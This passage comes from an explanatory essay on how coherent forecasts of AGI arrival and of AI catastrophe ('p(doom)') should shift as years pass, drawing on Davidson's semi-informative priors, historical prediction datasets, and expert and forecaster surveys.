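Davidson (2021) builds such a model in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, who has learned only how much effort went into the research each year and that AGI did not yet exist. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

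One estimate starts from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last n days. His answer was (n + 1) / (n + 2), as if we had also seen two earlier days, one with a sunrise and one without. If we treat each year of AI research as a trial and count 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 20%.

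Davidson thinks this is too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. He therefore lets the user choose the probability of success on the first trial, 1/N, and a number of "virtual successes", v, which controls how strongly failures count. After n failures, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is:

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

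In the model, p is the true chance of success on each trial and stays constant. Only the forecaster's estimate of p falls, because a long run of failures is more likely if p is small. Davidson gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar country who has seen ten days without rain. With one virtual success, a visitor who initially put the chance of rain on a given day at 1/2 lowers it to 1/12, while one who started at 1/50 lowers it only to 1/60. The second visitor's estimate changes less because she already expected little rain.

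The number of virtual successes, v, represents how sure she is of her first estimate. If that estimate is 1/100 a year, fifty years without AGI lower it to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1, and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson finds the first of these updates much too large and the last much too small, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. A forecaster with a very large v is in effect the one with a constant hazard, who learns nothing about it from years without AGI.

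With one virtual success the chances of failure in successive years multiply to something simple, and the probability of AGI within w years comes out as w / (N + n + w − 1). For N = 300, n = 64 and w = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%, which is Davidson's central estimate for 2036 when each trial is a calendar year. For a rolling ten-year window, the same formula gives:

| First-trial probability | Within ten years, at the start of the field | Start of 2021 | Start of 2031, if no AGI |
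|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 90.9% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The probability falls in every row, because the estimated hazard is always lower at the far end of the window than at the near end. But the falls are small except in Laplace's row. Davidson similarly concludes in his analysis for 2036 that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't arrive soon. In his framework, a probability below about 5% for 2036 must come mainly from a low first-trial probability, so anyone who holds it would have expected a very long wait even in 1956.

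So the first-trial probability matters most, and it is also the hardest input to justify. Davidson gets his range of 1/1000 to 1/100 by comparing AGI with other things, such as ambitious technologies that scientific fields have tried to build and well-known mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about one in 170 a year. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. (Readers who come to the model through Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide, should know that it gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That is his estimate for AGI by 2036. His first-trial figure is 1/300.)

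### Counting research and computing power instead of years

AI research is arguably more likely to succeed in a year when a thousand people work on it than in a year when ten do. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. The other is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation (compute) ever used to develop a single AI system.

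For researchers, he first assumes that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research and development from 1930 to 2014. A field growing at that rate would get about four trials a year, and he sets the chance per trial so that such a field would have the same prospects as before. But AI has grown faster. The number of peer-reviewed papers, his preferred measure, rose by about 11% a year over two decades, which gives between ten and eleven trials a year. The additional past failures lower the chance per trial, but there will also be many more trials, so the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

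This makes the rolling ten-year probability higher, but it still falls with each year that passes without AGI. If research grows at a steady percentage rate, the number of trials each year is constant, and each failure lowers the estimated chance of success per trial.

With one virtual success, the hazard for a year is roughly the number of trials in that year divided by N + n, where N and n now count trials. A year of failures increases N + n by a percentage equal to the hazard, so the hazard rises the next year only if the number of trials a year grows by a larger percentage. In the central case for researchers, the hazard is only about 0.5% a year, so even slight growth in the number of trials a year is enough. A forecaster who foresaw this growth would raise her ten-year probability in years when every trial failed, even though she had learned nothing encouraging.

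The result of the compute version is sensitive to forecasts of growth. Davidson assumes that between 1956 and 2020 the price of computation fell by a factor of 10¹¹ and spending on the largest system rose from $1 to the $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost, so compute grew by an average factor of about 1.9 a year. He expects the price to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. Compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year if the largest system costs $100 million in 2036, or about 2.5 if it costs $100 billion. He gets a 7% probability of AGI by 2036 in the first case and 13% in the second, assuming that one doubling of total research is worth five doublings of compute and keeping a first-trial probability of 1/300 for calendar years. His central estimate for compute is higher, at 15%, mostly because he gives half the weight to a much later starting date, which leaves fewer failures to count.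 After weighing all three definitions and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he arrives at 8%.

Davidson also tries models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success on the next trial starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. A forecaster with this view could raise her ten-year probability for decades and then lower it for decades, with no news except that AGI had not arrived.

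Davidson's framework deliberately excludes evidence about how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, though he acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. The exclusion makes the framework useful for judging how much of a change in a forecast the passage of time can explain. In the central calendar-year version, ten more years without AGI lower the ten-year probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When someone's ten-year probability moves by twenty points in a year or two, a model like this can't explain the change, and we should look for what she learned about AI.

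## Years until AGI and the expected arrival date

Many people give a single number instead of a probability, such as saying that AGI is eight years away or that it will arrive in 2035. Anyone who knows today's date can convert one into the other. A forecaster who keeps the same arrival date has to lower the number of years by one each year, while repeating the same number of years moves the date one year later each year.

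A single number summarises a whole range of possible dates, and forecasters don't always say which summary they mean. It could be the *mean* (the average of the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities), the *median* (the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived), or the *mode* (the most likely single year). In January 2027, the forecaster with a constant 10% hazard could truthfully say that AGI is ten years away (her mean), that it is about six and a half years away (her median), or that the most likely year is 2027 (her mode), since every later year has a smaller chance.

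### The mean

The mean arrival date is the sum of the possible dates, each weighted by its probability. Each of those probabilities is a martingale, so the mean date is one too, provided it exists. A coherent forecaster therefore can't expect her mean date to move earlier or later on average, so her mean number of years remaining should fall by exactly one per year on average.

For this to work, the average has to include the cases in which AGI arrives, and the count has to go below zero afterwards. Suppose we date any arrival to the end of its year. The forecaster with the 10% hazard says "ten years" in January 2027. Looking ahead to January 2029, she sees a 10% chance that AGI will have been around for a year (a count of −1), a 9% chance that it will have just arrived (0), and an 81% chance that she will still say "ten years". The average is −0.1 + 0 + 8.1, or 8, two years less than in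 2027.

On the no-event path, her mean date moves later to balance the possibility of an early arrival. Let m be the mean number of years remaining and h the hazard rate. Over a short period of length d, AGI arrives with probability hd, in which case the mean date moves m years earlier, to the present. Otherwise it moves later by some amount x. The average change must be zero:

hd × m = (1 − hd) × x

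When d is very small, x is approximately h × m × d, so the mean date slips at a rate of h × m, the hazard times the mean years remaining. *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* (Gupta and Bradley, 2008) gives the equivalent formula for a machine component's expected remaining life, m′ = hm − 1, where the −1 accounts for the passage of time.

For forecasts made once a year, a year without AGI moves the expected arrival date later by h(m − 1) / (1 − h) years, where h is the probability the forecaster gave to AGI arriving that year and m is her mean number of years until arrival. With h at 10% and m at ten years, the date moves by 0.1 × 9 / 0.9 = 1 year. If her mean is ten years and her date moves three years later, the absence of AGI explains the whole change only if she had given it a 25% chance of arriving that year. A 5% chance would explain a change of only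 about half a year, so she would need to point to discouraging news to account for the rest.

It also matters whether the hazard is rising or falling. *Stochastic orders and aging classes based on quantile residual life*, a paper on reliability theory, notes that the mean remaining life falls when the hazard is rising and rises when the hazard is falling. So for each year that passes without AGI, a forecaster's mean date should move later by less than a year if she thinks AGI is getting likelier every year, and by more than a year if she thinks it is getting less likely.

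Many forecasters have no finite mean arrival date. If a forecaster gives any chance that AGI will never arrive, the mean wait is infinite. It can also be infinite for a forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive eventually. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of still waiting after w years shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/w, which is too slow for the mean to be finite. The mean is also infinite under all the settings that Davidson prefers in his model.

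A common remedy is to average only over the cases in which AGI arrives ("2034, if it happens at all"). This gives a finite number in many cases, but the number is no longer a martingale. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that current methods are enough, in which case AGI will arrive in 2030. If they aren't, there is a 25% chance that it will arrive in 2050 and a 75% chance that it never will. Given that it arrives, 2030 is four times as likely as 2050, so her average is 2034. But if she is about to find out whether current methods are enough, her answer will soon be either 2030 or 2050, with equal probability, which averages 2040. She can therefore expect her forecast to move six years later without being incoherent.

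A forecaster can more safely count "never", and any arrival after a distant year such as 2100, as an arrival in that year. The expected arrival date then always exists and is a martingale, but it depends on the year she chooses.

### The median

The median doesn't have this problem as long as AGI is more likely than not to arrive at some point, and it is usually what people mean when they define their timelines carefully. Its rate of slippage follows from the survival function. At time t, with no AGI so far, the median date M is the date at which the chance of still having no AGI is half of what it is now:

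S(M) = S(t) / 2

As t increases, M has to move to keep this true. Differentiating both sides gives S′(M) × M′ = S′(t) / 2. By the definition of the hazard, S′ is −h × S, so:

h(M) × S(M) × M′ = h(t) × S(t) / 2

Since S(M) equals S(t)/2, these terms cancel, leaving:

M′ = h(t) / h(M)

The median date slips at a rate of *the hazard now ÷ the hazard at the median*. For arrival by the median date to be as likely as not, a fixed total of hazard has to lie between today and that date. When a year passes without AGI, that year's hazard no longer counts toward the total, so the median has to move late enough to replace it. If a year near the median has eight times as much hazard as the year that has just passed, the median moves an eighth of a year later.

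Three views about the hazard show how much this can vary. The table gives dates as decimals, so 2034.5 is the middle of 2034. The only new information between January 2027 and January 2028 is that AGI did not arrive in 2027.

| Yearly chance of AGI from 2027 | Mean date, January 2027 → January 2028 | Median date | Most likely year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 6% and so on | 2035.5 → 2035.7 | 2034.6 → 2034.7 | 2033 → 2033 |
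| 10% every year | 2037.0 → 2038.0 | 2033.6 → 2034.6 | 2027 → 2028 |
| Laplace's rule, after 70 years of failure | none | 2098 → 2100 | 2027 → 2028 |

If the chance of AGI rises steadily from year to year, the median arrival date moves only about 0.1 years later after the first year without AGI, because 2027 had only a 2% chance of AGI, while a year near the median has a 16% chance. The median moves about 0.2 years later after the second year without AGI and 0.3 after the third, because she had given those years higher chances. With a constant hazard, it moves exactly one year later for each year without AGI.

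Under Laplace's rule, the median arrival date moves two years later for every year that passes without AGI, because the median wait after n years of failure is n + 1 years. In Davidson's version, the date moves by about 2 to the power 1/v years, where v is the number of virtual successes. That is two years when v is 1 and four when v is 0.5, the lower end of his preferred range. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, a paper in operations research, proves that only one family of distributions makes the median wait grow linearly. This family arises when the hazard is constant but unknown and our uncertainty about it follows a gamma distribution. The paper applies the model to the length of strikes, but the same model also describes an AGI forecaster who learns from each year of failure.

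A median can also jump. Suppose someone gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036, and a 40% chance of never arriving. In January 2027 her median is early 2035. Each year without AGI moves it half a year later, until it reaches late 2036 in January 2030. After one more year without AGI, she gives it only a 47% chance of ever arriving, so her median becomes "never". The jump happens because her probability of "never" has crossed 50% after rising a little every year, not because she became disillusioned about AI in 2030.

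### Predictable changes in the median

Passing time isn't the only legitimate reason for a predictable change in a median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to AGI in 2030 and a 40% chance to AGI in 2050, and will learn tomorrow which it is. Her median today is 2030. Tomorrow it will be 2030 with probability 60% and 2050 with probability 40%, so her expected median is:

0.6 × 2030 + 0.4 × 2050 = 2038

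She expects her median to be eight years later tomorrow than it is today, even though almost no time will have passed when she learns the answer. If we swap the probabilities, her median today is 2050 and her expected median tomorrow is 2042, eight years earlier. In both cases her mean is a martingale, so its expected value tomorrow equals its value today: 2038 in the first version and 2042 in the second.

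This happens because a median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of a date, so a 40% chance of arrival in 2050 affects it no more than a 40% chance of arrival in 2500. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* makes a related point about forecasts of two AI milestones. Because the median is not linear, we can't check someone's median for the gap between the milestones by subtracting one median date from the other.

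Taking the median of her possible future medians, instead of their average, works for the 2030 and 2050 example but fails for the forecaster with the 10% hazard. Her median in January 2027 is mid-2033. With no other news, she sees a 90% chance that it will be mid-2034 a year later, so the median of her future medians is mid-2034. *Conditional generalized quantiles based on expected utility model* (2023), a paper on measuring financial risk, cites a proof by Kupper and Schachermayer that, within a broad class of summaries, only one family passes this kind of test in general. That family includes the mean as a limiting case but doesn't include the median.

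A coherent forecaster still can't be *certain* that her median date will have moved later by next year. If she were, then in every possible future, her probability next year of AGI by today's median date would be below 50%. Her probability today must equal the average of those future probabilities, so it would also have to be below 50%, but by the definition of a median it is 50%. She can, however, be 90% or even 99% sure that her median will move later.

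A forecaster is therefore easier to judge by how her probability for a single date changes than by how her median changes. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) describes a similar difficulty in planning under uncertainty, where a planner who wants to maximise a median outcome has to change which percentile she aims at as events unfold.

### The most likely year

Conditioning on a year without AGI leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining years unchanged, so the mode, which is the most likely arrival year, doesn't move until that year has passed. With chances of 2%, 4%, 6% and so on, the mode stays at 2033 until 2033 has passed without AGI. It then moves to 2034 and advances by one year with each further year without AGI.

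If a forecaster's most likely year for AGI moves from 2033 to 2036 while 2033 is still in the future, she must have learned something besides the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet. But if she had given 9% to 2033 and 8.9% to 2036, even a trivial piece of evidence could have reversed their order.

It is also easy to mistake a mode for a date by which the forecaster thinks AGI will probably have arrived. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then, and his median was 2030. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within about a year and another 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Forethought objects that most people treat a named year as the point after which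 they can complain that the event hasn't happened. Even if all of Kokotajlo's probabilities were right, there would be a 73% chance of reaching that point without such AI.

### "Always twenty years away"

People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away (or thirty, in some versions). The implied criticism is that forecasters keep repeating a comfortable number and ignore the passage of time.

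If the number is a median, repeating it can be coherent. A forecaster with a constant hazard of about 3.4% a year will say "twenty years" every year until AGI arrives. But she pays for it in probability. Each time she says it, she gives herself only a 50% chance of getting through the next twenty years without AGI. If she said it in 1960, 1980 and 2000, and AGI had still not arrived in 2020, she had seen three such periods go by. At the outset, she gave this history a probability of:

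0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If "twenty years" was her mean, the hazard was 5% a year, and sixty quiet years had a chance of only about 4.6%.

She gave this outcome a 12.5% chance, the same as three heads in a row, so it doesn't prove her wrong. It does count against her relative to people who thought it more likely. Someone with a hazard of 1% a year gave sixty years without AGI a 55% chance, more than four times hers. If we had thought the two equally credible in 1960, we should now favour the more sceptical one by more than four to one, at least if all we know about AGI is that it took longer than sixty years.

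The same evidence should also have changed the forecaster's own estimate, unless she was certain of her hazard rate. A person who said "twenty years" in 1960 and updated on AGI's failure to arrive, as in Laplace's rule, would have said forty years in 1980, sixty in 2000 and eighty in 2020. To keep saying "twenty", she would have needed a steady run of encouraging news, as would a forecaster whose figure for 2030 never falls.

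The same forecast is less likely to stay unchanged through a given number of years without AGI if its interval is shorter. Repeating "five years away" through thirty such years has a probability of 1 in 64, because AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in each of the six five-year periods.

### The historical predictions

In practice, the accusation concerns predictions made by different people across a whole field. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested it on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year by which the predictor gave AI a 50% chance, if stated. Of the 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts.

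Armstrong and Sotala considered two explanations for why predictions cluster around twenty years away. One is that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, an idea known as the Maes-Garreau law. The data didn't support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The other is that twenty years is convenient, because it is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove her wrong during her current career. They called the clustering among experts weak evidence that experts prefer that range. They were more troubled that experts, non-experts and the 15 predictions that had already failed all showed much the same pattern.

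Both of those comparisons had problems. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. The column they read as "expert" apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, so several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong then repeated the analysis with better categories. The predictions still clustered, though more loosely, with 36% of them falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among AGI researchers and 27% among other AI researchers, so the groups did differ.

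AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that the comparison with failed predictions has a selection problem. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the ten-year predictions have failed, along with two-thirds of the twenty-year ones and a third of the thirty-year ones. Half of the failed predictions are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the rest even if people's forecasting habits never change. If the horizons are the same, early and late predictions must have differed.

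A direct test is whether the predicted wait changed over the decades. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the database reduced to 65 predictions by removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries. The correlation between the date of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI was only 0.13. If everyone had predicted the same calendar date, later predictions would have given shorter waits and the correlation would have been strongly negative. The data therefore fit the joke reasonably well, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to establish a long-run pattern.

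Six public predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But a survey of 63 researchers by Donald Michie in the 1970s had a median of fifty years, longer than most surveys since, although it seems to have offered no options between twenty and fifty. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. The short waits in the early public predictions may therefore reflect who chooses to make predictions more than what researchers believed.

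None of this can show that any particular person was incoherent, because the coherence rules apply to one person's successive forecasts. AI Impacts also points out that some reasonable priors look the same after time has passed, as the constant hazard does. Still, an unchanging wait is a mild sign that predictors were paying little attention to developments in AI. More recent forecasts no longer fit the joke. Over five years, the average wait on Metaculus shrank from about fifty years to about five, according to Forethought.

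### Repeated forecasts by company leaders

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly made similar short-range forecasts. In an April 2024 interview, he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). In the same interview, he said that if AGI means AI smarter than the smartest human, it was "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk*, 2024). A month later, when a Google employee asked him how long it would be until AGI, he replied "Next year". By the end of 2025, he was predicting that xAI could achieve AGI within a couple of years, perhaps as soon as 2026 (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026*, 2025).

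The forecaster's expected wait for AGI had hardly changed in twenty months. If we treat "the end of next year" as a median, it was about 1.7 years away in April 2024, which corresponds to a constant chance of about one in three each year. On that view, there was a roughly even chance that twenty months would pass without AGI and leave him saying much the same thing, so one repetition is weak evidence against him. If he kept saying "within two years" for ten years, the chance of AGI not arriving in that time would be about 3% under his own forecast.

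Forecasts that give different dates don't always conflict. Cheddar's *AI intelligence will be smarter than some humans within a year* notes that in 2023 Musk said AGI would be achieved by 2029. A person who expects AGI in 2025 can agree with that. Similarly, someone whose median is 2030 could say "as soon as 2026", because the phrase describes an early possibility.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has instead kept to a calendar date. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view. Over those six months, the expected wait had shortened by six months.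 We should see this if Anthropic thought powerful AI had almost no chance of arriving in that period, or if modest evidence of faster progress had offset the small delay implied by its not having arrived.

Redwood Research assumes that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, though Redwood's own estimate is only about 6%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that such systems would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. Suppose a forecaster at that time gave 50% to arrival by March 2027 and 95% to arrival by the end of 2030, with the 45% between those dates spread evenly. If March 2027 comes without powerful AI or any other news, her median moves to the spring of 2029, so she can coherently say "two years away" again. If the spring of 2029 also comes without it, her median is only about one year away. To say "two years away" a third time,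 she would have to abandon her earlier confidence about 2030 for some reason other than the passage of time.

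## P(doom) with a deadline, without one, and conditional on AGI

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People often give the number without saying what counts as doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for well-known researchers, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Paul Christiano's 46% on that list is his probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but he gives only about 20% to human extinction as a result of building it.

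A p(doom) question can ask about a catastrophe at any time, by a calendar date, within a moving window, or in one particular year. It can also ask about a catastrophe on the condition that AGI arrives, which needs separate treatment. For the others, take a forecaster who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening in each year until the end of 2100, a 0.1% chance in each year of the next century, and no chance after that. If nothing happens and she learns nothing else, her answers change like this:

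| AI catastrophe… | January 2027 | January 2052 | January 2077 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ever? | 22.0% | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| by the end of 2100? | 13.8% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| within the next hundred years? | 16.0% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| in the year 2090? | 0.176% | 0.185% | 0.195% |
| in the coming year? | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Her probabilities for "ever" and "by the end of 2100" are martingales, but they fall in any record we could have, because no one would be left to record a doom that happened. Her "ever" figure drops by only about 0.16 points in the first year, and it wouldn't drop at all that year if she thought the danger began only in 2040. So the passage of time is almost never the reason someone's p(doom) changes by several points in a year.

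Her probability of a catastrophe in 2090 is also a martingale, but it rises in quiet years. A catastrophe can happen in 2090 only if none has happened earlier, and each quiet year makes it more likely that 2090 will arrive without one.

The hundred-year question covers a rolling window, so the probability she gives isn't a martingale. In this example, it falls because she thinks the next century will be less dangerous than this one.

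### The tournament's three deadlines

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with good records on short-range questions. They gave probabilities that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also forecast a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these medians:

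| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

We can use the forecasts for three deadlines to work out how they should change over time, if we treat each row of medians as one person's view. This is only approximate, since different people may be at the median for different dates. If there is no extinction and no other news, the AI experts' 3% for 2100 should fall only to 2.98% by 2030, and to 1.9% by 2050. So if one of these experts now gives a noticeably different figure for 2100, she has changed her mind for some reason other than the passage of time.

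The two groups also disagree about when the danger is greatest. The superforecasters put the average yearly chance of extinction nearly five times as high in 2051–2100 as in 2031–2050, while the AI experts put it about 30% lower in the later period. Suppose we asked both groups about extinction "within the next twenty years" at the end of 2030 and again at the end of 2050, with only quiet years in between. If the risk after 2050 is spread evenly, it would be coherent for the superforecasters' answer to rise from 0.03% to 0.14% and for the experts' to fall from 1.1% to 0.8%.

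### A hundred years or no limit

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. *Critical review of The Precipice* notes that about ten percentage points of this came from unaligned AI. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes more than extinction. Hadshar points out that Ord's deadline is 2120, so his figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's figures for 2100.

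Such details are easily lost when people repeat a number. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives Ord's estimate as a one in six chance of humanity "being extinguished this century", which changes both the deadline and the event. The change of deadline made little difference in 2020, because a 10% risk from AI spread evenly over the hundred years to 2120 is about 8% by the end of 2100. But the gap between "this century" and "the next hundred years" grows as 2100 approaches. A reader who adopted Ord's 10% in 2020, and by 2050 had seen no catastrophe and no other reason to change her mind, should then say about 7% for the original deadline of 2120. If she still says 10% for "the next hundred years", her deadline has moved to 2150.

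Surveys let us check whether respondents pay attention to the deadline. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". There were three versions of the question, and each respondent saw only one. Respondents also answered a more general question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which roughly means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This question asked them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports these results:

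| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run effects (e.g. human extinction), assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The median was the same with and without a hundred-year limit, and the mean was 1.8 points lower with it. The answers varied so widely that this gap between groups could easily be due to chance. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. We can't tell which, because nobody answered both versions.

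The other wordings made a larger difference. The median for extinction caused by our inability to control AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI, even though the first is a case of the second and so can't be more probable. The gap in means was also larger than chance would be likely to produce. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 10% and 5%. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were otherwise alike, mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong seems to have made people more worried.

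The mean probability of doom was 9% when the question assumed HLMI and 16.2% when it didn't. If anything, the assumption should raise the probability, unless AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe without reaching HLMI. The question's format may partly explain the lower mean, since people who have to divide 100% among several outcomes may leave less for the worst one.

The same report cites a much larger effect from a study by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in different ways. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events.

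These effects make it risky to compare figures from different surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put AI Impacts' first question to an audience at Harvard University, with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses, and got a mean of 50.5% before the event began. If respondents took "unimpeded" to mean that nobody intervenes, they were answering a conditional question. Ord's estimate, by contrast, allows for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk. The Harvard audience was also self-selected, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after AI Impacts' respondents. The difference between 16.2% and 50.5% is therefore almost no evidence of how AI researchers' views have changed.

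### Doom given AGI by 2040

A coherent forecaster can expect her answer to a question that starts "if AGI arrives by 2040" to rise or fall on average, even though the question's wording and dates don't change. This makes it different from other questions about a fixed claim.

Suppose she thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, there is a 90% chance of AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that AGI arriving by then leads to doom, perhaps because there is less time to make it safe. If progress is slow, these chances are 30% and 10%.

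| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Now, before she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| AGI by 2040 *and* doom | 27% | 3% | 15% |
| Doom *given* AGI by 2040 | 30% | 10% | 25% |

The 60% and 15% in the last column are averages of the figures to their left. The 25% isn't. It comes from the definition of conditional probability, as 15% divided by 60%. If she is about to find out whether progress is fast or slow, her answer to the conditional question will soon be 30% or 10%, with equal probability:

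0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

She says 25% today and expects to say 20% on average once she knows the pace, yet she has made no mistake. Most of the ways in which AGI could arrive by 2040 involve fast progress, so supposing that it does arrive by then makes fast progress more likely. Of her 60% for AGI by 2040, 45 points come from the fast case and 15 from the slow one. On the supposition that AGI arrives by 2040, she therefore gives fast progress a probability of 75%, not 50%:

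0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%

Her conditional probability is a martingale only under probabilities that assume AGI by 2040. She thinks AGI may well not arrive by then, so the conditional probability can drift under her actual probabilities.

The general rule follows from conservation of expected evidence. Let A be the condition and D be doom, and let P₀ and P₁ be her probabilities now and later. "A and D" is an ordinary claim, so its expected probability later is its probability now. Dividing by P₀(A) gives:

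P₀(D | A) = expected value of [P₁(A) × P₁(D | A)] / P₀(A)

Her conditional p(doom) today is a weighted average of the answers she might give later, with more weight on those she would give when AGI by 2040 looks more likely. If the news that makes AGI by 2040 look more likely also makes it look more dangerous, she should expect her conditional p(doom) to fall. If the same news makes it look safer, she should expect it to rise. For example, if we swap the 30% and 10% in the table, she says 15% now and expects to say 20% on average later.

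A trader can't profit from the drift. Suppose he buys a contract for $25 that pays $100 in the event of doom, on the understanding that all trades are cancelled and refunded if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040. (We can ignore the difficulty of collecting the money.) He resells it once the pace is known. If progress is fast he sells at $30, but he keeps the $5 profit only if AGI arrives by 2040. If it is slow he sells at $10, but he bears the $15 loss only if AGI arrives by 2040. The chance of keeping the profit is 45% and the chance of bearing the loss is 15%, so his expected gain is zero:

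0.45 × $5 − 0.15 × $15 = $0

The drift disappears if news about whether AGI will arrive by 2040 has no bearing on how dangerous it would be, or if the condition is certain to be met. Someone who is nearly sure that AGI will arrive eventually can therefore treat the probability of doom given that AGI ever arrives as approximately a martingale. The drift matters most when the condition has a near deadline that may well be missed.

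### The conditional answer in quiet years

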